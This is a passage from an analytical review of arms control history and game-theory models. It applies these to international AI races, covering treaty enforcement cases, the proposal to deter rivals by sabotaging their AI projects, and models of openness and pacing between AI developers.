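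That is nearly a sixfold difference, but the matching can't fully account for hidden intentions, because a government that secretly wants the bomb will try to look like one that doesn't. The start and end dates of secret programmes are also uncertain. According to CSIS, an unmeasured factor would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. But of 13 statistical studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

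Broader reviews give less reason for optimism. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022) reviewed 224 studies from many policy areas, pooled the 82 of higher quality, and found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that showed potential to make other treaties more effective, including those on security. But the pooled results also cover human rights and environmental treaties, where a violation seldom threatens another government, so they may not apply to rivals who watch each other's weapons closely.

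Strict verification might also drive away the states that plan to cheat, which would make the remaining parties look more law-abiding. Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, looked for one sign of this in a database of 128 arms control agreements. They found no significant relationship between the number of verification mechanisms in an agreement and the share of signatories that failed to ratify it. If anything, a slightly larger share of signatories ratified the agreements with more verification. That is mildly encouraging, but the study covers only signatories, and a state that objects to inspectors may never sign.

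Individual cases can provide evidence that these statistics lack. One test is what a government was doing just before it signed. In 1921, the United States was building 15 capital ships that it was willing to scrap, which suggests a deep agreement, although the American public was tired of military spending and Congress might have cancelled some of the ships anyway. Another test is what happens when a limit ends. Britain's two battleships of January 1937 suggest that the treaties had been restraining it, while the slow American programme suggests that by then they hardly affected the United States.

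From 1954 to 1978, oil tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal limit of oil at sea. New rules then required tankers to install separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain a ship that had no certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space. Tanker owners had clearly been unwilling to comply before the new rules, so selection can't explain the improvement.

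American compliance with the ban on germ weapons is almost no evidence that the ban is strong, since Nixon had already given the weapons up. Finland's destruction of a million landmines is much better evidence that a treaty can change behaviour. Its army had wanted to keep them, and the government left the mine ban treaty when it judged that it needed mines again.

### Do rivals have to be on good terms first?

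The National Institute for Public Policy (August 2026), an American think tank, repeated another of Colin Gray's quips: "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?"

Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, argue that arms control doesn't have to wait for good relations. States have signed agreements in bad times as well as good, and negotiations often last through several changes in the political climate. In their account, a government can make a deal with a rival it doesn't trust, as long as it believes the rival also benefits. States that wait for relations to improve can therefore miss a chance to avoid some costly or dangerous part of the competition.

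Their main example of an agreement made when relations were bad is the INF Treaty, but relations had improved a good deal by the time Reagan and Gorbachev signed it. The naval conference of 1921 is a somewhat better example. Costlow (2022) writes in *Five Arms Control Lessons* that the prospects for arms control seemed slight at the time, with a revisionist power growing in Asia.

Bad times can also produce ideas that governments use later. Gallagher's *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* traces the idea of partial nuclear arms control to a State Department panel led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in the early 1950s. The panel proposed limiting nuclear forces enough that neither superpower had to fear a sudden knockout blow, with only as much verification as Moscow could tolerate. Neither government was ready for such a deal, and the first SALT agreement came about two decades later.

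Wan and colleagues are closer to Gray's position. They sorted the same 128 agreements, dating from 1817 to 2021, by how the parties oversee compliance. Nearly 40 percent have no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues infer from this that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. But relations between Washington and Moscow were still fairly good in the early 2000s, and in 2002 the two governments signed a treaty on nuclear warheads with no verification provisions of its own. Good relations may therefore also make governments feel that they don't need inspectors.

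William Lippert's *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* offers a rough test of which combinations of conditions went with success. He scored 22 agreements since the First World War from 0 to 1, mainly by how long they lasted and whether the parties went to war, and compared them using qualitative comparative analysis. Eight of the 15 agreements that involved a great-power rivalry were full successes, compared with five of the seven that did not, so rivalry may have made success less likely without ruling it out.

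The kind of limit made a bigger difference. Of the nine agreements that capped a country's total forces, three were full successes, and two of these were settlements with defeated or formerly occupied powers after the Second World War and the Cold War. Of the 13 agreements without such caps, ten succeeded. Many of these only kept troops out of a particular place, such as the Åland Islands in the Baltic. Lippert scored the Washington treaty 0.4 and the London treaties 0. His scoring is harsh on these treaties because it counts the war that followed but leaves out the battleships that countries didn't build in the meantime.

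### Verification, parity and military usefulness

The bans on germ and chemical weapons are useful to compare because both forbid possession outright and nearly every state belongs to both. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret germ weapons programme despite the ban, which had no inspectors. Russia later destroyed some 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons under a ban that did have them. The Soviet Union had collapsed in between, and Western governments helped Russia pay for the destruction, so inspectors were not the only difference. But without them, other countries would have had little reason to believe the weapons were gone.

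The landmine ban shows that members may comply without inspections if they have little desire to cheat and can leave with six months' notice. Inspectors matter most when a government wants the weapon, can hide it, and wants the benefits of appearing to comply.

An arms control agreement does not need equal terms. Egel and Vaynman note that a weaker state may accept an unequal agreement because the alternative is worse, as Germany did at Versailles in 1919. Japan accepted a limit of 60 percent of American battleship tonnage for more than a decade. However, both countries abandoned their limits in the 1930s, once they thought they could do better without them. The Mine Ban Treaty has the same rules for every party, but this did little to reassure Finland, because the neighbour it feared was not a party. A government deciding whether to stay in a treaty cares more about the balance with its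 actual rival than about whether the terms are equal.

Military usefulness partly explains why some of these limits lasted longer than others. American planners saw little need for germ weapons, and poison gas is much less effective against troops with masks and protective suits. But mines became valuable again to countries that feared a Russian invasion. None of the four agreements made a great power permanently give up a weapon that its armed forces still considered important. The naval treaties came closest, but they let every major navy keep some battleships and build other kinds of warship.

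## What happens after cheating is discovered?

Catching a cheater doesn't guarantee a penalty. In January 1961, when the debate over a nuclear test ban was mostly about how to detect secret explosions, the American strategist Fred Iklé published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that a government planning to cheat would think about how to escape punishment as well as detection. Such a government might scare the other side out of responding, find a way around the response, or accept the consequences.

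Before a violator faces any consequences, the injured state has to notice the violation, establish who is responsible, decide that it is serious, and act. If each step has an independent 90 percent chance of success, about two-thirds of violations will bring a response, but at 70 percent only about a quarter will.

The defence analyst Brad Roberts reviewed forty years of such failures in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (2001). In the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but it couldn't convince many friendly governments, and some concluded they couldn't rely on American evidence. Roberts adds that governments may find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to help punish a violator. They also disagree about which violations are serious. Middle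 Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members showed little in Iraq's.

Iklé had little faith in world opinion, because the public forgets quickly. He thought sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and would probably need the backing of military measures. In a 1960 RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, he distinguished measures that restore the military situation that would have existed without an agreement from measures that go further.

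In the repeated arming game, the victim of cheating threatens restoration, meaning a return to racing. This threat can deter a state that values the agreement, but not one that signed under pressure and would rather race. Such a state gains if its cheating succeeds and loses nothing if it fails. Iklé summed up this cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter it, the other states must be ready to leave it worse off than if it had never signed, for example by building more weapons than they otherwise would have. They then have to bear the cost and the greater risk of an arms race themselves.

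### The available responses

| Response | What makes it credible | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Private complaint** | Strong evidence and a harsher response in reserve | The violator denies everything and plays for time |
| **Added inspections** | A right to demand them, or a benefit the violator would lose by refusing | The violator hides the evidence or keeps inspectors out |
| **Matching the violation** | A weapon that the injured state wants and can soon build | The injured state has no use for the weapon |
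| **Sanctions** | Trade that the violator needs, and support from its other partners | Other countries keep trading with it |
| **Withdrawal** | Limits on the injured state that the violator wants to keep | The violator is now free to build openly |
| **Force** | Vulnerable targets and a willingness to risk war | The attack misses its targets or starts a larger conflict |

Complaints can work if a government keeps making them. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards, so that they could not guide a nationwide missile defence. In 1983, the United States discovered a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and facing the wrong way. The Soviet government offered one explanation after another, but the United States insisted for six years that the radar be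 dismantled, and in September 1989 Gorbachev agreed to destroy it.

This is the only peaceful success among the four cases in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe 2018), a report by the National Institute for Public Policy. The other three are Germany after 1919, Iraq after 1991 and North Korea. Koch and colleagues suspect that how much each side cared mattered most. In most of the cases, the violator had more at stake than the enforcers. But the report covers only cases in which a state had already cheated, so it can't show how often fear of a response prevented cheating.

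Democracies have particular reasons to hesitate before responding. Their leaders must justify to the public a response that may hurt their own country, often with evidence that intelligence agencies want to keep secret. They may also have told voters that the agreement was a success. A response is stronger if allies join in, but each ally has its own trade to protect and its own view of the threat. Koch and colleagues note that America's allies doubted the Krasnoyarsk radar was a serious violation. If those allies had been parties to the treaty, they would probably not have pressed the issue for six years, as the United States did.

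### Germany, 1919 to 1936

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to an army of 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks, military aircraft and submarines. Allied inspectors could go anywhere in the country as often as they liked. In practice they worked through a German liaison committee, whose first head was a general opposed to the treaty, and the Germans nearly always knew about "surprise" visits in advance.

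The Allies got results when they threatened to occupy more territory. In the summer of 1920 they set new deadlines for cutting the army and ending conscription, and Germany quickly met most of their demands. It also destroyed nearly all its tanks and heavy artillery. But Britain thought the treaty too harsh and wanted the inspections to end soon, while France wanted strict enforcement. After French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in 1923 over unpaid reparations, Germany shut out inspectors from those two countries for most of the year.

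In the 1920s the German army was preparing to rearm. From 1925, designers at the arms firm Krupp worked on tanks that they called tractors. Almost a thousand German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained at a secret air base at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union. No single violation changed the balance of power, so Britain could treat each as minor, but together they gave Germany the designs and trained men for a modern army.

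The Allies knew about some of Germany's violations. In December 1924, their control commission reported that Germany had rebuilt its general staff, was training volunteers and had too much military equipment. Ten months later Germany signed the Locarno Pact, which promised to respect its western borders, and the Allies did not want to spoil the improving relations. They pulled their troops out of the northern Rhineland in January 1926. That December, the former head of government Philipp Scheidemann described Germany's secret cooperation with the Soviet Union in a speech to the German parliament, but the inspectors left on schedule a month later.

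Hitler made Germany's arms violations public in March 1935, when he announced an army of 36 divisions and an air force. Britain, France and Italy protested. In June, Britain signed a naval agreement that let Germany have submarines and build a fleet of up to 35 percent of British tonnage. When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, France would act only if Britain joined it, and Britain referred the matter to the League of Nations. Historians generally think that the small German force would have retreated if challenged, but French leaders greatly overestimated its strength, which deterred them from acting.

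### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, but its ban on ground-launched missiles, which began at a range of 500 kilometres, stayed in force. According to American officials, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in the late 2000s. It first fired the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for testing missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired it over less than 500 kilometres from a mobile ground launcher. Each test could look legal on its own, but the two kinds of test together showed that the missile was banned.

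In 2013 the United States privately raised concerns that a Russian missile violated the INF Treaty, and in July 2014 it made the accusation public. Russia at first denied that the missile existed. It later admitted to having the 9M729 but said its range was only 480 kilometres. It also accused the United States of placing launchers in Romania that could fire cruise missiles. The Obama administration considered economic and military responses but took none of them publicly. By early 2017, American officials were saying that Russia had deployed the missile.

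In December 2018, NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the American accusation that Russia's ground-launched cruise missile violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Two months later, the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. On 18 August, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile of its own.

About eleven years had passed since the first tests. In the repeated arming game, with the same payoffs as before, a state that expected a response this late would comply only if its discount factor δ were at least 0.94. Withdrawal was also a weak penalty, since it freed Russia to build more of a missile it already had. But the United States had another reason to leave, because China, which had never joined the treaty, had built many missiles of the banned ranges.

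Perkovich's *No Losers* suggests that Russia may have cheated because the military balance had shifted against it since 1987. If so, adjusting the limits might have helped more than a penalty. Russian officials had complained since at least 2007 that neighbours could build missiles that Russia could not. But Russia cheated secretly when it could have withdrawn openly, and that kept the United States bound by the treaty while Russia built its missile.

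### Chemical weapons in Syria

In August 2012, President Obama warned that using chemical weapons in Syria's civil war would cross a "red line". On 21 August 2013, a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Obama prepared to strike, but the British parliament voted against taking part, and he asked Congress for approval that he seemed unlikely to get.

Russia, Syria's ally, then helped to arrange a deal. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of them left the country in June 2014. Air strikes could hardly have removed so much. Even a doubtful threat of force made Syria give up most of its arsenal, perhaps because President Assad could not be sure that Congress would refuse to authorize it.

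It was not enough to make him comply fully. From 2014 the government attacked its opponents with chlorine, a common industrial chemical that Syria could legally own. It had also kept some sarin, which it used at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. International investigators blamed the government for several attacks, and in November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. The Security Council lost its way of establishing who was responsible, although investigators could still collect evidence that someone had used the weapons.

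The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base after the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun. A year later, after a chemical attack on Douma, it struck three sites together with Britain and France. The strikes were small partly because Russian forces were in Syria and the attacking countries did not want to fight them. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021. Inspectors gained better access only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. This fits Roberts's 2001 observation that compliance has rarely been restored without a change of regime.

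### Iran and the return of sanctions

Under the nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran limited its uranium enrichment to 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent typical of weapons, and accepted close inspections. In return, other countries lifted many of their sanctions. The negotiators worried that Russia or China would veto any attempt to punish a violation, so they included a provision, known as "snapback", that would restore sanctions by default. A party that accused Iran of a serious breach could notify the UN Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote.

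In May 2018, President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal and restored American sanctions, although Iran was complying. Iran waited a year, then began to exceed the deal's limits, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent. The threat of sanctions can deter a state only if complying would spare it from them. Once Iran faced severe sanctions whether or not it complied, it had much less to lose by enriching. Perkovich judges that Iran came much closer to being able to make nuclear weapons than it would have under the deal.

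The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, but most of the Security Council replied that it had given up that right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany waited until 28 August 2025 to use it, less than two months before the provision expired. They waited partly because snapback restored all the UN sanctions at once, so using it against a small violation would have ended what remained of the deal. The sanctions returned in late September. Russia and China called the move invalid. A year later, the UN committee overseeing the sanctions was paralysed (Kossaify 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*).

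Before the Europeans acted, Israel and the United States had already bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and further strikes followed in a second war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The strikes did heavy damage but ended inspections at the sites they hit. In September 2026, the IAEA referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years.

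Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in November that it could not discuss monitoring while President Trump was threatening further attacks (Naharnet, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling". Inspectors had still not returned to the sites bombed in 2025 (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The attacks may have set Iran's nuclear programme back by years, but without inspectors nobody outside Iran can be sure how much nuclear material survived or where it is.

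### Sabotage as enforcement for AI

Some strategists expect states to use force or sabotage against dangerous AI projects too, with or without a treaty. The best-known proposal is "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang 2025). Under MAIM, a state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would disable the project before it succeeded. Since every major power could expect this, none would make the attempt.

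Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to stop a rival's AI project before its owner can benefit, whereas under mutual assured destruction they threaten nuclear retaliation after an attack. States would begin with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. If that failed, they could move on to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as the default outcome of an AI race. They want governments to make it safer by agreeing on which projects would provoke an attack, building data centres away from cities and letting rivals inspect them.

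*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents for sabotage, including Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. In these cases the target could not do the same to the saboteur. MAIM would have to work between nuclear powers, each with enough information and ability to sabotage the other.

Critics doubt that states could agree on when to attack. Hendrycks's main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. In *Refining MAIM*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay, David Abecassis argues that waiting until then would be far too late, because the step from automated research to a decisive weapon could be very short. A state could also approach the line gradually, with no single moment that justified an attack. Rendall and colleagues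 point out that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering, so part of that approach has already happened.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that in most projections, automated AI research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They add that a threat can work without an exact threshold. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. But the automation of research is harder to recognize than an unmistakable event like the shutdown of a power grid, because it is a matter of degree and outsiders would have to judge it from stolen documents and satellite pictures.

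Jason Ross Arnold makes a related objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on new algorithms, which are much harder to see. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, American officials said it had taken them by surprise. A state could just as easily see chips stockpiled for cloud services and wrongly conclude that a rival is pursuing superintelligence. Suppose 5 in every 100 large projects are dangerous, and intelligence agencies raise the alarm over 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the harmless ones. For every 100 projects, they would flag four or five dangerous ones and nine or ten harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms would be false.

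Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that their transparency proposals would help. This is fair, but Abecassis points out a circularity in the original proposal. It expects the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, yet without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat.

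RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warn of escalation in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, because states might attack too early on bad intelligence. They also argue that the threat of sabotage may not deter, because a state that halts its project loses much the same as one whose project is sabotaged. Iklé identified the same problem with restorative measures. A state may as well race if the worst outcome is ending up where it would have been had it stopped. A harsher penalty would have to hit other targets, which would raise the risk of war.

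Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and that disabling its project is self-defence. They add that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. That state would have to spend heavily to protect its project, which would slow its research and reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable argument that MAIM can delay a project, which is a weaker claim than that it would deter every state from starting one.

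Sabotage may not cause much delay. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to an earlier one. Abecassis cites an estimate that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant, damaged only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Chips spread across many sites and owners would be harder to hit. In the war games Abecassis has seen, sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never stopped them. Hendrycks and Khoja counter that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground, and that its supply chains are fragile.

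Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires each side's AI projects to remain vulnerable to attack, which is more plausible for today's largest data centres than for future projects. If developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider dangerously unstable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead propose making the AI industry more resilient, so that a rival would gain less by striking it.

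### Penalties written in advance

Rivals could agree on penalties that increase with the severity of the violation. If two countries limited the size of their training runs, their treaty could provide that an undeclared data centre leads to an inspection within a week, that refusing the inspection stops deliveries of new chips, and that a run above the limit releases the other side from its own promise. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a loose version of such a scale. Its members can suspend a violator's rights, recommend collective measures or take the case to the Security Council.

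Mild first steps make a response more likely, since a government needs less evidence and less courage to request an inspection than to bomb a data centre. They also limit the harm from mistakes. If two-thirds of alarms are false, responding with inspections wastes some time, but responding with sabotage may start a war. Snapback lacked such steps, which is partly why the Europeans waited so long to use it.

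But a written scale of penalties works only while the violator wants something the agreement provides. Threatening to cut off chips would not help Arland if Borland made its own, and if Borland expected superintelligence within months, it might accept every penalty on the list. The penalties would also have to escalate faster than the project advanced, and snapback's 30 days could be too long. Hendrycks and Khoja see sabotage as a route to enforceable agreements, because rivals who fear it have a reason to accept inspections. Iran's refusal to discuss monitoring under threat of attack is evidence against this. A state will let inspectors in to avoid an attack only if it believes that compliance will prevent one.

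## Does openness about progress slow a race or speed it up?

Openness can slow a race or speed it up, depending on what rivals learn and whether they can respond to it. States need information about each other to catch cheating in time, but the same information can give them reasons to race harder. This problem is separate from the risk that inspections will expose military weaknesses, because it can arise even if neither side expects a war.

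Openness might show a state how capable its rival is, how much care the rival is taking, or how dangerous the technology is. A state that learns its rival is far behind can relax, while two states that learn they are close may both cut corners on safety. If a state can see that its rival has slowed down, it risks less by slowing down too. Evidence of danger is a reason for caution, but it may also suggest that whoever found it is ahead. Researchers have modelled each of these effects, though the newest models concern AI companies rather than states.

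### Knowing who is ahead

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal article 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80 percent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster.

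A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 after a disaster, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and μ = 2. If each knows only its own capability, its best choice is a safety level of half that capability. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. The effect of openness then depends on how close the teams are:

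- With capabilities of 1.6 and 1.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 under private information and only 0.2 under public information. Openness raises the risk of disaster from 20 to 80 percent.
- With capabilities of 1.0 and 0.1, the leader chooses 0.5 under private information, because it fears that the other team may be stronger. Under public information it chooses 0.9, so openness lowers the risk from 50 to 10 percent.

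The table shows the average risk over all possible capabilities, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High enmity, skill matters more** (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Lower enmity, cutting corners matters more** (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Public information is more dangerous than private information in the first row and safer in the second. Complete ignorance is safest in both, because a team that doesn't know its own strength can't tell whether cutting corners would help. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research was close to this state in 2013, but companies that constantly test their models are no longer in it. More competitors can also raise the risk. With five teams instead of two, the risk in the first row rises to about 67 percent under both private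 and public information.

### When a small lead decides the race

In that model the best performer always wins, although real research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states developing a dangerous military technology. The states choose safety levels and receive payoffs much as before, but state i now wins with probability:

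e^(mkᵢ) / (e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ))

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and k is a state's capability minus its safety level. The parameter m measures how decisive a lead in k is. A state that is 0.2 ahead in k wins 55 percent of the time if m = 1 and 88 percent of the time if m = 10.

A race is more decisive when a given lead in capability makes winning more likely. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety then does more to improve a state's chances. Decisiveness also determines whether openness about progress makes a race safer. In one simulation, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public information is riskier than private information when decisiveness (m) is above about 6, and safer below that. When m is about 6, a state with a lead of 0.2 has a 77 percent chance of winning.

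The reason is that public and private information create danger in different ways. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, and close rivals become much more careful when luck matters more. When capabilities are private, the danger comes from weak states that gamble on catching up, and their caution changes less. Openness need not do much harm even in a very decisive race. If m grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues, whose formulas give a risk of about 49 percent in this example with either kind of information.

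Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to become more decisive as researchers learn what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists still published important results on fission. By 1942, the United States and Britain were much surer that a bomb was possible. The American government then spent heavily to build one quickly, and it went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. This fits their model, but the war with Germany would have encouraged secrecy and haste anyway.

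Other cases differ in how much rivals knew about each other's progress and how far apart they were. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States, which was close behind, hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Most countries know they are far behind the nuclear powers and don't try to catch up.

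The fourth case is the missile race. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961, the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles, while it had 40 itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure of the Soviet numbers might have prevented a dangerous build-up. But the United States had over 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the American build-up came after it learned that it was ahead.

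A visible gap may also fail to calm a hostile laggard. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of states, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Very hostile rivals are harder to restrain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) therefore considers a deal in which the leader shares other discoveries and the laggard gives up the dangerous technology. If technological leadership is very valuable, the deal works only for some sizes of gap.

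### Seeing a rival stop

In Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's models, players choose their safety levels once, so they cannot slow down in response to each other. Information becomes more useful when they can. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would probably support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

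*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), cites this exchange and models two companies that each develop a technology until they choose to stop for good. A company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either company is developing, a disaster may wipe out the profits of both. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

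If each company sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, the race ends at a definite point, where each can stop knowing that the other will follow. Fudenberg and Koh then add a delay before a company notices that its rival has stopped, and a chance that the rival is a "crazy" type that never stops. They define trust as the probability that the rival is rational.

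The companies might stop on the same date. Each is then tempted to keep going until it confirms that the other has stopped. Faster news strengthens this temptation, because a company that keeps going while it waits for confirmation does so for less time and runs less risk of disaster. Stopping together therefore requires more trust when news is faster.

Alternatively, one company might stop first and hope that the other follows when it finds out. Faster news helps because the first company spends less time falling behind while the danger continues. The next table applies the formulas to one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, in which a race would last one period on average before disaster.

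| Average delay before a company notices a stop | Trust needed for any stopping | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 periods | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 periods | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1.25 periods | 10.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.5 periods | 7.9% | 7.9% |

When trust lies between a row's two figures, the companies may stop together or race until disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. At 8.3 percent trust, for example, they can still stop together if the delay is four periods, but they race for certain if better monitoring cuts it to two. Stopping becomes possible again only when the delay falls to about 0.56 periods. These trust levels are all low because racing is almost suicidal in this example.

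Transparency and trust can thus partly replace each other for a company considering whether to stop first. But in this example, no amount of trust is enough if the news delay averages more than 15 periods, and even instant news is not enough if trust is below about 5 percent. For companies that plan to stop together, transparency and trust have to rise together.

Much of this depends on the assumption that companies that stop cannot start again. Fudenberg and Koh note that if they could, the threat to resume might support an earlier stop, but similar threats could also prolong a race. A real pause would usually be reversible, so better monitoring might not undermine it in the way the table suggests.

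### Progress that stays inside the laboratory

In September 2026, Amodei called on developers to slow down enough for safety research and institutions to catch up. In a second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine when profit-seeking companies would do this voluntarily. In their model, two companies each choose a development speed between zero and one, which they can change at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, also between zero and one. No disaster can occur while the most advanced technology stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster may end both companies' profits.

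"Pacing" means that both companies advance at speed g. If they can see each other's progress, the threat of a race can keep both at that speed. But AI companies use their newest models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume that a model becomes visible, earns money and creates risk only after a lag. During that lag, a company can race in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts.

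For example, if g is 0.5, a company's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as a rival's progress lowers them, and companies discount the future heavily (α = 2, β = 1 and r = 3 in the paper's notation), pacing is worth 0.40 to each company. With a hazard of 0.6 per unit of time whenever technology is ahead of safety, racing is worth less than pacing (0.385) if the rival notices at once, but more (0.444) if it notices after half a unit of time.

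The longest lag at which pacing can hold in this example is about 0.09. If the hazard is 0.9, the limit is about 0.61, nearly seven times as long. If the hazard is below 0.5, pacing fails however short the lag. If it is 1 or more, pacing can hold at any lag, because a side wouldn't gain from racing even if its rival never responded.

As in the repeated arming game, slow detection makes cheating more attractive. But here the cheater keeps its lead after discovery, since both companies then race at the same top speed. Fudenberg and Koh see this as an argument for evaluators who work inside AI companies and report on unreleased models. They mention METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Such reports would make pacing possible in more cases but wouldn't guarantee it, because with any lag the companies may still end up racing.

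Knowing a rival's capability can increase the danger in *Racing to the Precipice*, but it supports restraint here because the companies can change course. A company that learns a rival is pulling ahead will respond, and expecting that response discourages the rival from trying. When neither side expects a response, each learns only how much it could gain by cutting corners.

### When a warning spurs competitors

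On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and started a programme to help others fix the flaws. The warning helped defenders but also showed competitors what Anthropic could now build. The head of OpenAI called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found verifiable evidence of a danger and can publish a warning or stay silent. A warning lets defenders reduce the risk of an accident. A rival laboratory then either keeps to its planned schedule or speeds up. The warning proves only that the danger is real, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the rival can also infer that the sender's project is more likely to be advanced.

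In Ding's numerical example, the rival loses 6 by speeding up after a warning, including the added risk of an accident. In return, it gains 10 if the sender is at an advanced stage and nothing otherwise, so it will speed up only if it thinks there is at least a 60 percent chance that the sender is advanced. Of the laboratories that find a danger, 70 percent are advanced, so if all of them had to publish warnings, the rival would always speed up after one.

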